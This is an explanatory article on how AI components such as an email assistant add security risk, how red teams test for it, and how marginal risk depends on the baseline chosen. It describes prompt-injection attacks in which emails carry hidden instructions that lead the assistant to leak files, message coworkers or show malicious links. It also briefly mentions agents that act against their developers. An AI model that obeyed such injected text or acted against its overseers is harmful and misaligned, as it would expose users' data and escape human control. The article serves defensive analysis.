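# The risks that AI components add to software systems, and how red teams test for them

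## AI components, the systems around them, and red teams

An AI component is a trained model, together with its prompts and data, that does one job inside a larger piece of software. It might filter spam, flag a suspicious payment or draft a reply to a customer. An AI-enabled system is the whole product, including the ordinary code, data stores, permissions, network and users. Examples include chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents, which can take actions through tools. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, describes such systems as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software.

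*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is the US research organisation MITRE's framework for securing AI-enabled systems. It defines an AI-enabled system more formally, as an IT system that uses AI to infer from its input how to produce outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers both a spam filter and an agent that runs a warehouse.

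Adding an AI component to software changes what can go wrong, and whoever builds or buys the product will want to know how much risk the component adds (its marginal risk). Red teaming is one way to find out. The testers act as a realistic adversary, or as an ordinary user who runs into the system's failures, and look for ways that harm could happen.

### An email assistant and its parts

An office email program might include an assistant that runs on a language model and can read the user's mailbox, look up company files and send messages. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar assistant that also handles the calendar as a case study. A user might ask the assistant for a project's current status, have it tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or have it answer an email with the information the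 sender wants.

Commercial products already do much of this. Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google was extending thread summaries and drafting help to more work and school accounts in November 2026. Microsoft's Copilot goes further, since Microsoft says it can also archive, delete and move messages and create inbox rules on command. Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, announced a move from single tasks to work across email and calendar. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox* that by the end of April 2026 Copilot could also triage mail and reschedule clashing meetings before the user asked.

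The assistant has seven parts that matter for risk:

| Part | What it does in the email assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Takes in text and returns text: summaries, drafts, and requests for the next action |
| System prompt | Gives the model the developer's standing instructions |
| Retrieval | Searches the mailbox and company files for material that bears on the request |
| Tools | Functions the model can ask for, such as sending a message |
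| Permissions | Limit which messages, files and functions the assistant can reach for this user |
| Ordinary code | Connects the other parts, checks the model's output and carries out actions |
| User | Makes the request and, in some designs, approves the result |

The model can do very little alone. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model in an assistant that tidies files has no access to the files or the operating system until a developer gives it tools.

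A system prompt is mostly plain prose. The one for the research email assistant in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) tells the model to answer questions using the user's received emails, mentions a tool for sending email, and forbids the model from using that tool in response to anything in a received email. That prohibition is only text for the model to read, whereas ordinary code enforces a permission whatever the model writes.

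For example, a supplier writes to ask when the company wants its next delivery. The user opens the message and types "reply with the date in our project plan." Ordinary code receives the request, notes whose account it came from and starts a search. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes the usual method. The system keeps an index of the user's mail and documents, converts the request into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and fetches the few indexed items that match most closely. Microsoft says that in Copilot this step reaches only data the user could already open.

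The code then joins the system prompt, the request, the supplier's message, the passage from the project plan and any other search results into one long text. The model processes that text and produces more text, which may include a tool call. This is a few structured lines that name a function ("send email") and supply its inputs, here the recipient and the body. The model only writes the call. Ordinary code reads it, checks it against the permissions and passes the message to the mail server, perhaps after showing the user a draft. Microsoft adds several more checks at this stage in Copilot, including security, compliance and privacy reviews.

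Some requests need more than one tool call. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant has to read the calendar and then write an email whose body depends on the calendar's contents.

The model receives the supplier's message in the same text as the user's instructions. An outsider with no account can therefore give text to the model, which chooses the next action, and the model may follow that text if it looks like an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

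Kressel and colleagues divide an AI-enabled system into four elements and require every risk to be addressed in at least one of them. The elements are the environment (infrastructure, network, computing power and storage), the AI platform (the application, AI software and operating system), the AI model, and the AI data, meaning the data for training and tuning the model. This division fits the email assistant a little awkwardly. The mailbox and company files shape nearly every answer, but they presumably count as storage, and none of the four elements includes the user.

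### Security terms

Security specialists usually sort harm to information under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these the three pillars of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see or share the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it and that it is authentic, according to the NIST definition reproduced on OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* page. Availability means that people can access and use it reliably and on time.

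Confidentiality, integrity and availability can all fail in the email assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say an attacker may aim to leak confidential plans, which breaks confidentiality. The attacker may also aim to message a coworker in the user's name, asking for approval of a sensitive action, which breaks integrity because the user never wrote the message. An attacker might also move an urgent email to a folder the user rarely opens, so that the information still exists but isn't available when it matters.

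Some harm fits none of these headings. An assistant can draft a hateful reply without leaking, altering or blocking anything. Microsoft's AI red team therefore tracks two kinds of impact, as described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Security impacts include stolen or manipulated data, and safety impacts include hate speech and content about self-harm.

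NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect it or take data out. An email program without AI already has several such points, including the login page, the mail server and the code that opens attachments. An AI assistant adds the text of every message and document that retrieval might fetch. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* illustrates this with Alice, who uses an email assistant in good faith, and Bob, who can only send her emails. If the developer hasn't constrained retrieval carefully, Bob's email may influence which of Alice's private documents the assistant retrieves and what it then writes.

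The example of Alice and Bob also contains a small threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, with what access, through which weakness, and to what effect. Bob is the person who might cause harm, and his access is the ability to send email. The weakness is the model's tendency to treat email text as instructions, and the effect is that private information leaves Alice's mailbox. NIST describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence.

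The threat model depends more on the system than on the model inside it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not consider the user a potential attacker of their email assistant, because the assistant has the same access as the user, who would gain nothing by attacking it. But for a shop's customer service chatbot, they treat text in the customer's own prompt as the main risk. The threat model of Bullwinkel and colleagues also includes ordinary users, who can cause a failure by accident.

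### Red teaming and other kinds of testing

Red teaming came to AI from security work. NIST's entry for *red team* describes an authorised group that imitates a potential adversary's capabilities against an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Sinha and colleagues call that imitation the defining feature of red teaming. Microsoft's team extends it to benign users. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation of safety and security. Read literally, that definition would exclude Microsoft's team, which tests Microsoft's own products, so usage hasn't settled. The broader sense, which includes in-house teams and accidental failures, is closer to what companies call red teaming.

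A penetration test is a narrower, bounded search for exploitable flaws, usually of known kinds, in a named system. NIST's entry for *penetration testing* describes assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, typically "under specific constraints". NIST's penetration testing control, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, lists time, resources and skills as examples of such constraints, and describes testing that goes beyond an automated scan. A companion control, reproduced by ATO Pathways, describes red team exercises as an extension of penetration testing. These exercises examine how well the whole organisation can defend itself, and may include deceiving staff by email or telephone.

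A penetration tester might spend a fixed number of days checking the service that connects the email assistant's model to the company files, looking for an outdated library or a missing permission check. A red team might start from a harm, say the company's confidential price list reaching a competitor, and try whatever route a competitor would plausibly use. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend working backward in this way, from the possible impact to the attack. The two practices overlap, though. In one of the definitions that NIST collects, penetration testers mimic real attacks and combine several vulnerabilities to gain more access, which sounds much like red teaming.

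Benchmarking means running a fixed set of test inputs and scoring the results, which makes it easy to compare many models. A benchmark could rank ten models by how often they refuse to write a fraudulent email, but it wouldn't show whether this company's assistant, with its particular files and permissions, can leak the price list. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm, which new benchmarks can then cover.

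General software testing checks whether a product is reliable and fit for its purpose, for example whether an email assistant sends replies to the right address and can handle an empty mailbox. These tests don't need an adversary. Spring and Bawa use the official term TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) and treat AI red teaming as part of AI TEVV, which is itself part of software TEVV.

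### What distinguishes AI from ordinary software

Sinha and colleagues argue that three properties set AI systems apart from other software: domain, emergence and opacity. These properties could explain why AI red teaming needs its own methods even if it belongs inside software testing.

Domain refers to the kind of work people give to AI. AI has developed most in tasks that conventional programs struggled with, such as recognising objects, translating text and driving vehicles, and testers need tools that suit those tasks. Sinha and colleagues cite autonomous vehicles, for which security specialists developed virtual simulators to assess whether an attack on a car's communication network could lead to a collision. Testers of the email assistant also need suitable tools, because its input is whatever people write to each other and no specification lists the valid messages.

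They use "emergence" to mean that models regularly succeed and fail in ways that people did not predict. One of their examples is a piece of data whose effect appears only much later in the pipeline. Common flaws in other software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control, and testers know roughly where to look for them. When a failure appears only in rare situations, testers often don't know how to start looking for it.

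Opacity makes a failure hard to understand even after a red team has found it. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that a team that finds a prompt which draws a harmful response from a model may not know how often the prompt would work again, why it worked, or what other wording would have a similar effect. Most organisations acquire their language models from someone else, and Kressel and colleagues say these organisations have "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them.

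Sinha and colleagues concede that some ordinary software is a black box too. Their examples are closed-source services that customers can reach only over a network, compiled programs distributed without source code, and poorly documented source code.

Spring and Bawa make the objection much more strongly. Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors often appear unpredictably, are hard to reproduce and can be difficult to trace to particular lines of code. Spring and Bawa also cite a 2021 vulnerability in the web server NGINX, where changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine. They conclude that AI does differ from other software, but not enough to justify a drastically different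 approach to testing.

The Therac-25 shows that software could be dangerous and unpredictable before AI. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI is unusually opaque, because investigators could eventually say what was wrong with the machine's code, whereas a model that follows the wrong instruction usually has no faulty line to find. Sinha and colleagues note that a small code change often fixes an ordinary vulnerability, while many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. They acknowledge exceptions among ordinary vulnerabilities, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that nobody can patch in general. The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sinha and colleagues also want AI red teaming to develop from existing security practice.

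The difference affects how testers report results. One demonstration is normally enough to show that the email assistant is missing a permission check. But an attack on the model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so testers repeat their attempts, often with automated tools. They then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reached its stated goal.

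## What marginal risk means and what it is compared with

Marginal risk is the difference between two totals. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, write it as a subtraction:

MR = ΔR = R(new) − R(baseline)

MARIA is a framework from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for deciding whether an AI system is riskier than the process it would replace. Marginal risk is R(new) − R(baseline), where R(new) is the risk of the new system and R(baseline) is the risk of whatever the evaluators compare it with. The result is positive if the new system adds risk and negative if it reduces risk.

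R is a list of risks of different kinds: performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. The subtraction therefore gives up to nine differences, which may conflict. An email assistant could easily do better on cost and worse on privacy. In MARIA, one system "dominates" another only if it is no worse on any of the chosen measures and strictly better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluators should call the systems incomparable and say which further tests or assumptions could settle the comparison. Many comparisons of real products will probably have this result, since an AI component tends to save work but also add some security exposure. MARIA also allows evaluators to combine the measures with weights, but then somebody has to decide how much an hour of saved work counts against a leaked email.

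### The arithmetic

All the figures in this example are invented. A mail system without AI has 4 data thefts per 1,000 mailboxes a year, all through stolen passwords. The company adds an assistant that warns users about fake login pages, and thefts through stolen passwords fall to 3. But outsiders can now send emails with hidden instructions for the assistant, which lead to 2 thefts. The marginal risk is therefore (3 + 2) − 4 = +1 theft per 1,000 mailboxes a year.

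The new route carries a risk of 2, which is twice the marginal risk. A red team that finds this route has found the risk of 2, but needs other evidence to work out the marginal risk of 1. If a safeguard then halves the new route's risk to 1, the total returns to 4 and the marginal risk is zero, even though the system still has a way to lose data that it didn't have before.

Now suppose the company already had an earlier assistant, with a total of 6 thefts. Compared with that assistant, the new system's marginal risk is 5 − 6 = −1. The vendor can correctly report a reduction and a critic an increase because they are using different baselines, so a figure for marginal risk means very little unless its baseline is stated.

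Counting thefts also treats them all as equally bad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety specialists traditionally think of risk as the severity and likelihood of harm together. Suppose a stolen password exposes 1,000 messages and a manipulated assistant exposes only 10. The system without AI then loses 4,000 messages per 1,000 mailboxes a year. The system with the new assistant has more thefts but loses 3,020 messages, almost a quarter fewer.

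### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

Evaluators often can't work out either total. Chen and colleagues give four reasons why the correct answers may be missing. Some can't be known, such as what a detained defendant would have done on bail. Others arrive too late, as when a supplier's fraud comes to light years after a government approved the supplier. Others would take too much expert time, such as having three experts spend five hours each on every paper that a conference receives. Finally, some organisations could collect the answers but prefer not to, because the records might embarrass their staff.

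MARIA gets around this by comparing what the two systems visibly do, in three ways:

- **Predictability.** Evaluators give a system the same input many times, or reword it without changing its meaning, and measure how much the output varies. They treat the steadier system as less risky.
- **Capability.** Evaluators compare benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, success rates, speed and cost.
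- **Interaction dominance.** The systems play each other at games with automatic scoring. In a persuasion duel, for example, each tries to shift the other's stated belief and loses points for shifting its own without good reason.

These are all proxies, and some are weak. Predictable behavior can still be harmful, as when an assistant leaks the same confidential file every time. A high capability score could be a good or a bad sign, because the framework assumes that a more capable system can also do more harm if nobody controls it.

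The framework's one case is an organisation that scores written applications. Two people mark each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third person steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation wants to replace one of the two reviewers with a language model. The evaluators had the model score each application ten times, tried paraphrased and reordered versions, and compared human–AI pairs with human–human pairs.

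Human and AI reviewers each scored consistently across repeated runs, but at systematically different levels. Agreement between a human and the AI was moderate and generally lower than agreement between two people. Using the AI changed how often the third reviewer had to step in, and there were signs that the AI might favour large vendors. Using it also saved time but introduced new risks of prompt injection and data leakage.

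That case covered only the first two of the MARIA framework's four phases, setup and comparison, and left out calibration and the final aggregation. It used predictability and capability but none of the games, and the published findings contain no figures. The evaluators therefore did not fill in the whole formula. They also assumed that the AI introduced no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. Whether that is true is part of what a company would want to find out, especially since the findings list prompt injection.

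Several of the same researchers later measured the marginal risk in a similar case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who assess suppliers' bids. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for human–human pairs and 2.8% for AI–human pairs, so the marginal risk was −0.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the organisation can safely adopt the AI process.

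The number is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it covers only the consistency of decisions, which is one small part of R. If the rates are shares of the 200 bids, a difference of 0.2 points is less than half a bid. The researchers also check the 2.8% against an acceptance limit of 5%, although under their own formula the limit should apply to the difference between the two processes. The number doesn't measure whether decisions are right, since an AI that made exactly the same mistakes as its human colleague would score perfectly. It also doesn't show what would happen if a supplier hid instructions in a bid.

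### Six steps for finding what a component adds

Where MARIA compares two processes that do the same job, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, start from a particular threat. They designed their framework for open models, meaning general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The question was how much such a release adds to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps:

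1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without the open model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 stop an analyst from counting old risks as new. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. Spam filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as voice-cloning scams and disinformation, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete analysis can't show on its own that open models increase the risk to society, though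 it isn't necessarily flawed.

They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI as well. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but a model tuned to a specific victim now let people with little skill make them. The judgement about vulnerabilities describes the models of February 2024 and assumes that the balance between attack and defence won't change dramatically as models improve. Using it now would require redoing the analysis with current models.

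All six steps apply to a component in a product, with some changes. Step 1 needs to be broader, because Kapoor and colleagues consider only deliberate misuse, and even without an attacker, an email assistant can send the wrong file to the wrong person. Steps 2 and 3 are usually easier for a company than for society at large, since the company may have records of past incidents and knows which filters and permissions it has. Step 4 needs evidence from the product itself, with its own files and tools.

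Step 5 changes most, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, while the maker of an email assistant can remove its ability to send messages, restrict which files it reads, or switch it off for everyone the same day. Step 6 matters at least as much for a product. As Lee and colleagues note, the supplier of a rented model may update it outside the system owner's control, and assumptions that held before the update may then fail.

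The original framework includes no way to weigh benefits against risks and covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and both limits also apply here. Even a good estimate of marginal risk therefore isn't enough to decide whether a company should add the component.

### Four possible baselines

Chen and colleagues name human-only work, a prior system and no system as possible baselines. They advise evaluators to report the difference from each baseline they use. For an AI component, it helps to divide prior systems into those with AI and those without it.

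| Baseline | What the difference measures | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No system | Everything the product adds, including the risks of its ordinary code | People rarely do without; they would use some other tool with risks of its own |
| Human process | Whether the AI does the job more safely than people did | Few organisations have measured how often their people go wrong |
| Same software without AI | What the AI component adds | The two versions need similar users and similar attackers |
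| Earlier AI | Whether an update made things better or worse | The earlier AI may already have been riskier than no AI |

The invented assistant scores +5 when compared with having no mail system, because a company without mailboxes has no thefts from them. That figure is correct but almost useless, because nobody is proposing to abolish email, and staff without it would send confidential plans some other way.

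A human baseline is more useful, but it isn't necessarily safe. Chen and colleagues write that organisations usually accept existing processes because they haven't caused a major failure or because nothing better is available. But these processes can be inconsistent and biased. Error rates also don't measure how widely the same mistake is repeated. A model that misreads a certain kind of request may do so in every mailbox, whereas two human assistants in different offices make different mistakes.

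The same software without AI is the best of the four baselines for measuring what an AI component adds, because both versions contain the same ordinary code, and its effects largely cancel out in the comparison. The earlier AI is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to install an update, but it shouldn't be the only one, or the company could keep improving a product that is still worse than the one it had before AI. If the vendor no longer sells a version without AI, evaluators will have to estimate how it would have performed. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow such hypothetical baselines.

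### Attackers who use AI themselves

Criminals use AI too. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of ransomware groups that use it to collect the email addresses of small businesses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. AI lowers the skill and time needed for each task, so attacks can become more frequent and more successful. These attacks reach a company's mail system whether or not the system contains an assistant, so they belong in both R(baseline) and R(new) and are not a risk added by the component.

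Leaving them out of the baseline can distort the result badly. In the invented example, if attackers' phishing improves over the next year, the software might suffer 6 thefts without the assistant and 7 with it. A company that compares this year's 7 with the old figure of 4 will blame the assistant for 3 extra thefts, when it added only 1. To avoid this error, the company needs to estimate how many thefts would have happened in the same year without the assistant. It could leave the assistant off some comparable mailboxes, though it would need many mailboxes to measure such rare events.

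An attacker may also use AI to write better hidden instructions for the assistant. Any resulting thefts count towards the component's marginal risk, because the test is whether the attack would have worked without the component, and hidden instructions would not have.

Research on cybercrime uses the term differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes as its baseline a world where attackers make no significant use of AI, and defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully. The scenarios range from phishing by low-resource criminals to espionage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), estimates such baselines from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews each scenario in full at least once.

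This is a valid use of the formula, but it measures how much attackers' use of AI adds to the danger facing everyone. A company that took the result as the added risk of its own email assistant would be wrongly attributing part of its baseline risk to the assistant. According to the methodology, its baseline doesn't apply in the same way to scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. Without AI, there is no such system to lose control of, so the marginal risk of that kind of harm is arguably the whole risk.

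### Baselines that creep upward

Suppose a company compares each release of its assistant only with the one before. In invented figures again, there are 4 thefts with the software without AI, 5 with the first assistant, 6 with the second, and so on up to 9 with the fifth. The company can truthfully report a marginal risk of +1 for every release, even though the number of thefts has more than doubled.

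Critics of marginal risk have the same worry on a much larger scale. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that large AI developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only 2023 technology, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. With post-AI baselines, each new model may look only slightly riskier while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let overall risk grow exponentially.

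The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, acknowledges this problem in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* and calls it "risk creep". One remedy is to fix the baseline at a certain date. According to the report, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, before safeguards. But the report also gives reasons against a permanently fixed standard. Such a standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and threats change over time for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI.

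The second reason also applies to an email assistant. With a baseline frozen in 2023, every improvement in criminals' phishing since then would count as risk added by the assistant. The baseline should be the software without any of the company's AI, facing today's attackers. This works reasonably well for a company that only builds email software. It works less well for a developer of frontier models, which can't treat all of the attackers' progress as independent of its own work, because attackers may now be using its earlier models.

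### Competitors as the baseline

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen AI developers with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered their competitors' risks when setting their own safeguards, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025, among the more explicit, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The reasoning is that refusing to help a criminal protects nobody if the criminal can already get the same help elsewhere.

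Williams and colleagues think the reasoning holds only under conditions that often fail. The criminal has to know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily. Using the two models together must offer no advantage over using one. The developer also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards correctly from outside, although it finds even its own models hard to assess. The argument is weaker still for accidents, since bad health advice from a second chatbot harms additional people. If every developer follows the same policy, the least responsible one sets the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

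There is little reason to use this baseline for a component inside a company's own software. A thief who wants this company's price list can't get it by attacking another company's email assistant. A buyer choosing between two assistants will want to compare them, but one assistant's failures don't become acceptable because the other performs worse.

### Whether a small increase can excuse a large total

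The most basic objection to marginal risk is moral. A person who endangers others can't usually defend themselves by pointing out that other people were already doing it, and "marginal risk" can sound like a technical name for that defence. Williams and colleagues offer an analogy from negligence law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because exposure at the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Each owner's marginal contribution to the death is therefore zero, but some courts would still hold each of them liable.

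The analogy is a good argument against using marginal risk as the only test, but it doesn't show that the subtraction is wrong or useless. Total risk is often very hard to estimate, particularly for rare disasters, and a comparison may be possible when a reliable total isn't. A company that wants to know whether its new assistant increased the risk needs the difference, but it makes a mistake if it treats a small or negative difference as permission to go ahead.

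One answer is to limit the total risk as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A regulator can also limit the increase, for example by requiring that the chance of a certain kind of cyberattack rise by no more than a set number of percentage points.

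A company could use both kinds of limit for its email assistant. If it can tolerate at most 3 thefts per 1,000 mailboxes, the invented system fails with 5, even though it scores −1 against the earlier assistant. The software without AI also fails, with 4, which the company couldn't learn from marginal risk alone. However, Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for frontier AI too unreliable for a strict rule of this kind. They recommend using such thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

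Another answer comes from European transport, where regulators have long compared new systems with old ones. French law requires a new metro or tram line to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The principle goes by the abbreviations GAMAB and GAME. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state service that oversees the safety of such systems, explains how to apply it. The rules deal with several of the critics' complaints:

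- The comparison has to take account of advances in good engineering practice, so the required standard can rise over time.
- A reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. Matching an unsafe system does not justify opening a new one.
- A new tram line earns no credit for taking people out of cars, which are more dangerous. The guide says that such credit would inevitably drag down the safety of future lines.
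- Fewer accidents to individuals, such as pedestrians, can't make up for a higher risk of accidents to many people at once, such as derailments.

The last rule restricts a trade that general risk management allows. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The French guide also permits some trades, such as offsetting a weak structural feature with a stronger one elsewhere. By the logic of the last rule, if an email assistant prevents hundreds of misaddressed messages, that benefit shouldn't offset a flaw that could expose every mailbox in the company. Its maker also shouldn't claim credit on the grounds that staff might otherwise paste confidential emails into a public chatbot.

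The transport rule is a good reply to the claim that comparing risks must lower standards. But it relies on a state authority to decide whether a reference system is acceptable, while software companies mostly choose their own reference systems. Many AI products also change too quickly to have two years of experience in one form. The guide also excludes public security matters such as vandalism and suspicious packages. It deals with accidents, whose past frequency predicts their future frequency fairly well, whereas an attacker who learns of a new route into a mail system can start using it the same day.

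## How the added risks are sorted into categories and matched with methods

A red team has to find a new route before it can measure how much risk the route adds, and it has limited time to look. A published list of things that can go wrong is an obvious place to start, but there are many. OWASP, an open community that writes guidance on software security, publishes a guide for translating between them. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to safeguards in 25 frameworks.

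Some of the lists sort risks by type, and others by where the risk sits in the system, which safeguard applies, or what the attacker wants. As a result, they put the same event in different categories, and only some of them help a tester decide what to do next.

### Three layers of risk

Sinha and colleagues arrange the risks of AI systems in three layers. Conventional security risks are at the centre, AI-specific technical risks surround them, and socio-technical risks, which involve people and society, are on the outside. Each layer affects how a red team should work.

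In the conventional layer, confidentiality, integrity and availability still apply, but AI gives attackers more to steal or break, including training data, model weights and the processes that train and run the model. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to estimate, before testing starts, what each AI asset is worth and how likely someone is to attack it. A company that rents the model in its email assistant doesn't hold the weights, so its most valuable AI asset is probably the searchable index of everyone's mail.

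The technical layer contains weaknesses that come from the model, such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the model misread them), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt injection. These failures can be rare and irregular, so Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests, tests under varying conditions and tools that search specifically for unusual failures.

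Sinha and colleagues also want red teams to report such weaknesses differently, because many have no known fix. Security specialists already keep one public catalogue for kinds of flaw (CWE) and another for specific flaws in particular products (CVE). Sinha and colleagues suggest the same separation for AI. A report on the email assistant would record its tendency to obey instructions in the emails it receives as a class of weakness, and each email that exploited this tendency as an instance. Blocking one of those emails would not remove the tendency.

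The socio-technical layer contains the most varied risks, including damage to users' mental health, misuse of a model against other people, and agents that act against their developers' intentions. Red teams are advised to bring in outside experts for some of these risks, such as psychologists for emotional harm and virologists for cases where a model might help with biological weapons. They should also limit their own exposure to disturbing material and offer support afterwards. These measures help little with an agent that acts against its developers' intentions. Sinha and colleagues note that the software itself is then the adversary, and that the closest existing practice is modelling insider threats, meaning employees who misuse access they already have.

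### Microsoft's form for a single finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues divide security risks into existing and new ones. Existing risks are typically in the system around the model, and include outdated components, passwords left in source code and missing input checks. New risks are typically in the model itself, and the main example they give is prompt injection. They think many discussions of generative AI security overlook existing risks.

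A tester will get more use from the form in which Microsoft's red team records each finding. It has these parts:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the red team is imitating, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the exact steps for reproducing it.
- **Weakness:** whatever in the system made the attack possible.
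- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

Where possible, the team takes its names for tactics and techniques from two MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems generally and ATLAS for attacks on AI.

Bullwinkel and colleagues break down an attack on an email-summarising assistant into actor, technique, weakness and impact. The actor is a scammer who sends a message with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant show the user a malicious link. The technique is prompt injection through a third party's content. The weakness is that language models often have difficulty distinguishing the system's instructions from the user's data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

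Unlike most lists, the form separates cause from effect. A finding can combine several weaknesses and lead to several impacts, and each weakness may need more than one remedy. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, so the form has been used a lot. Its vocabulary still tends to describe attackers. For a test of how a chatbot treats a user in distress, the form lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, although a user asking for help isn't trying to evade defences.

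### Sorting by location and by safeguard

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI, a framework laid out as a grid, for people who protect and assess systems. The rows are threats, such as poisoned data or a stolen model, and the columns are the framework's four elements: environment, platform, model and data. Where a threat affects an element, the cell lists the relevant controls (safeguards such as access limits) from NIST's general security catalogue. Each row also describes the risk that remains after the controls are applied. SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and gives assessors questions to ask a system's owner about each one.

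The categories leave out fairness, equity, explainability and reliability on the grounds that they are not directly related to security. That is a reasonable limit for a security framework, but a company could work through the whole grid and not discover that its AI assistant writes more curt replies to customers with foreign names.

NIST is preparing its own additions to the same catalogue, which it calls control overlays. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already runs a security programme and has implemented the catalogue's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. The overlay then covers only the controls that need something extra because of AI. This is close to measuring marginal risk against the same software without AI, and it has the same weakness, because an organisation that never implemented the ordinary controls would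 get a misleadingly short list. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may revise it.

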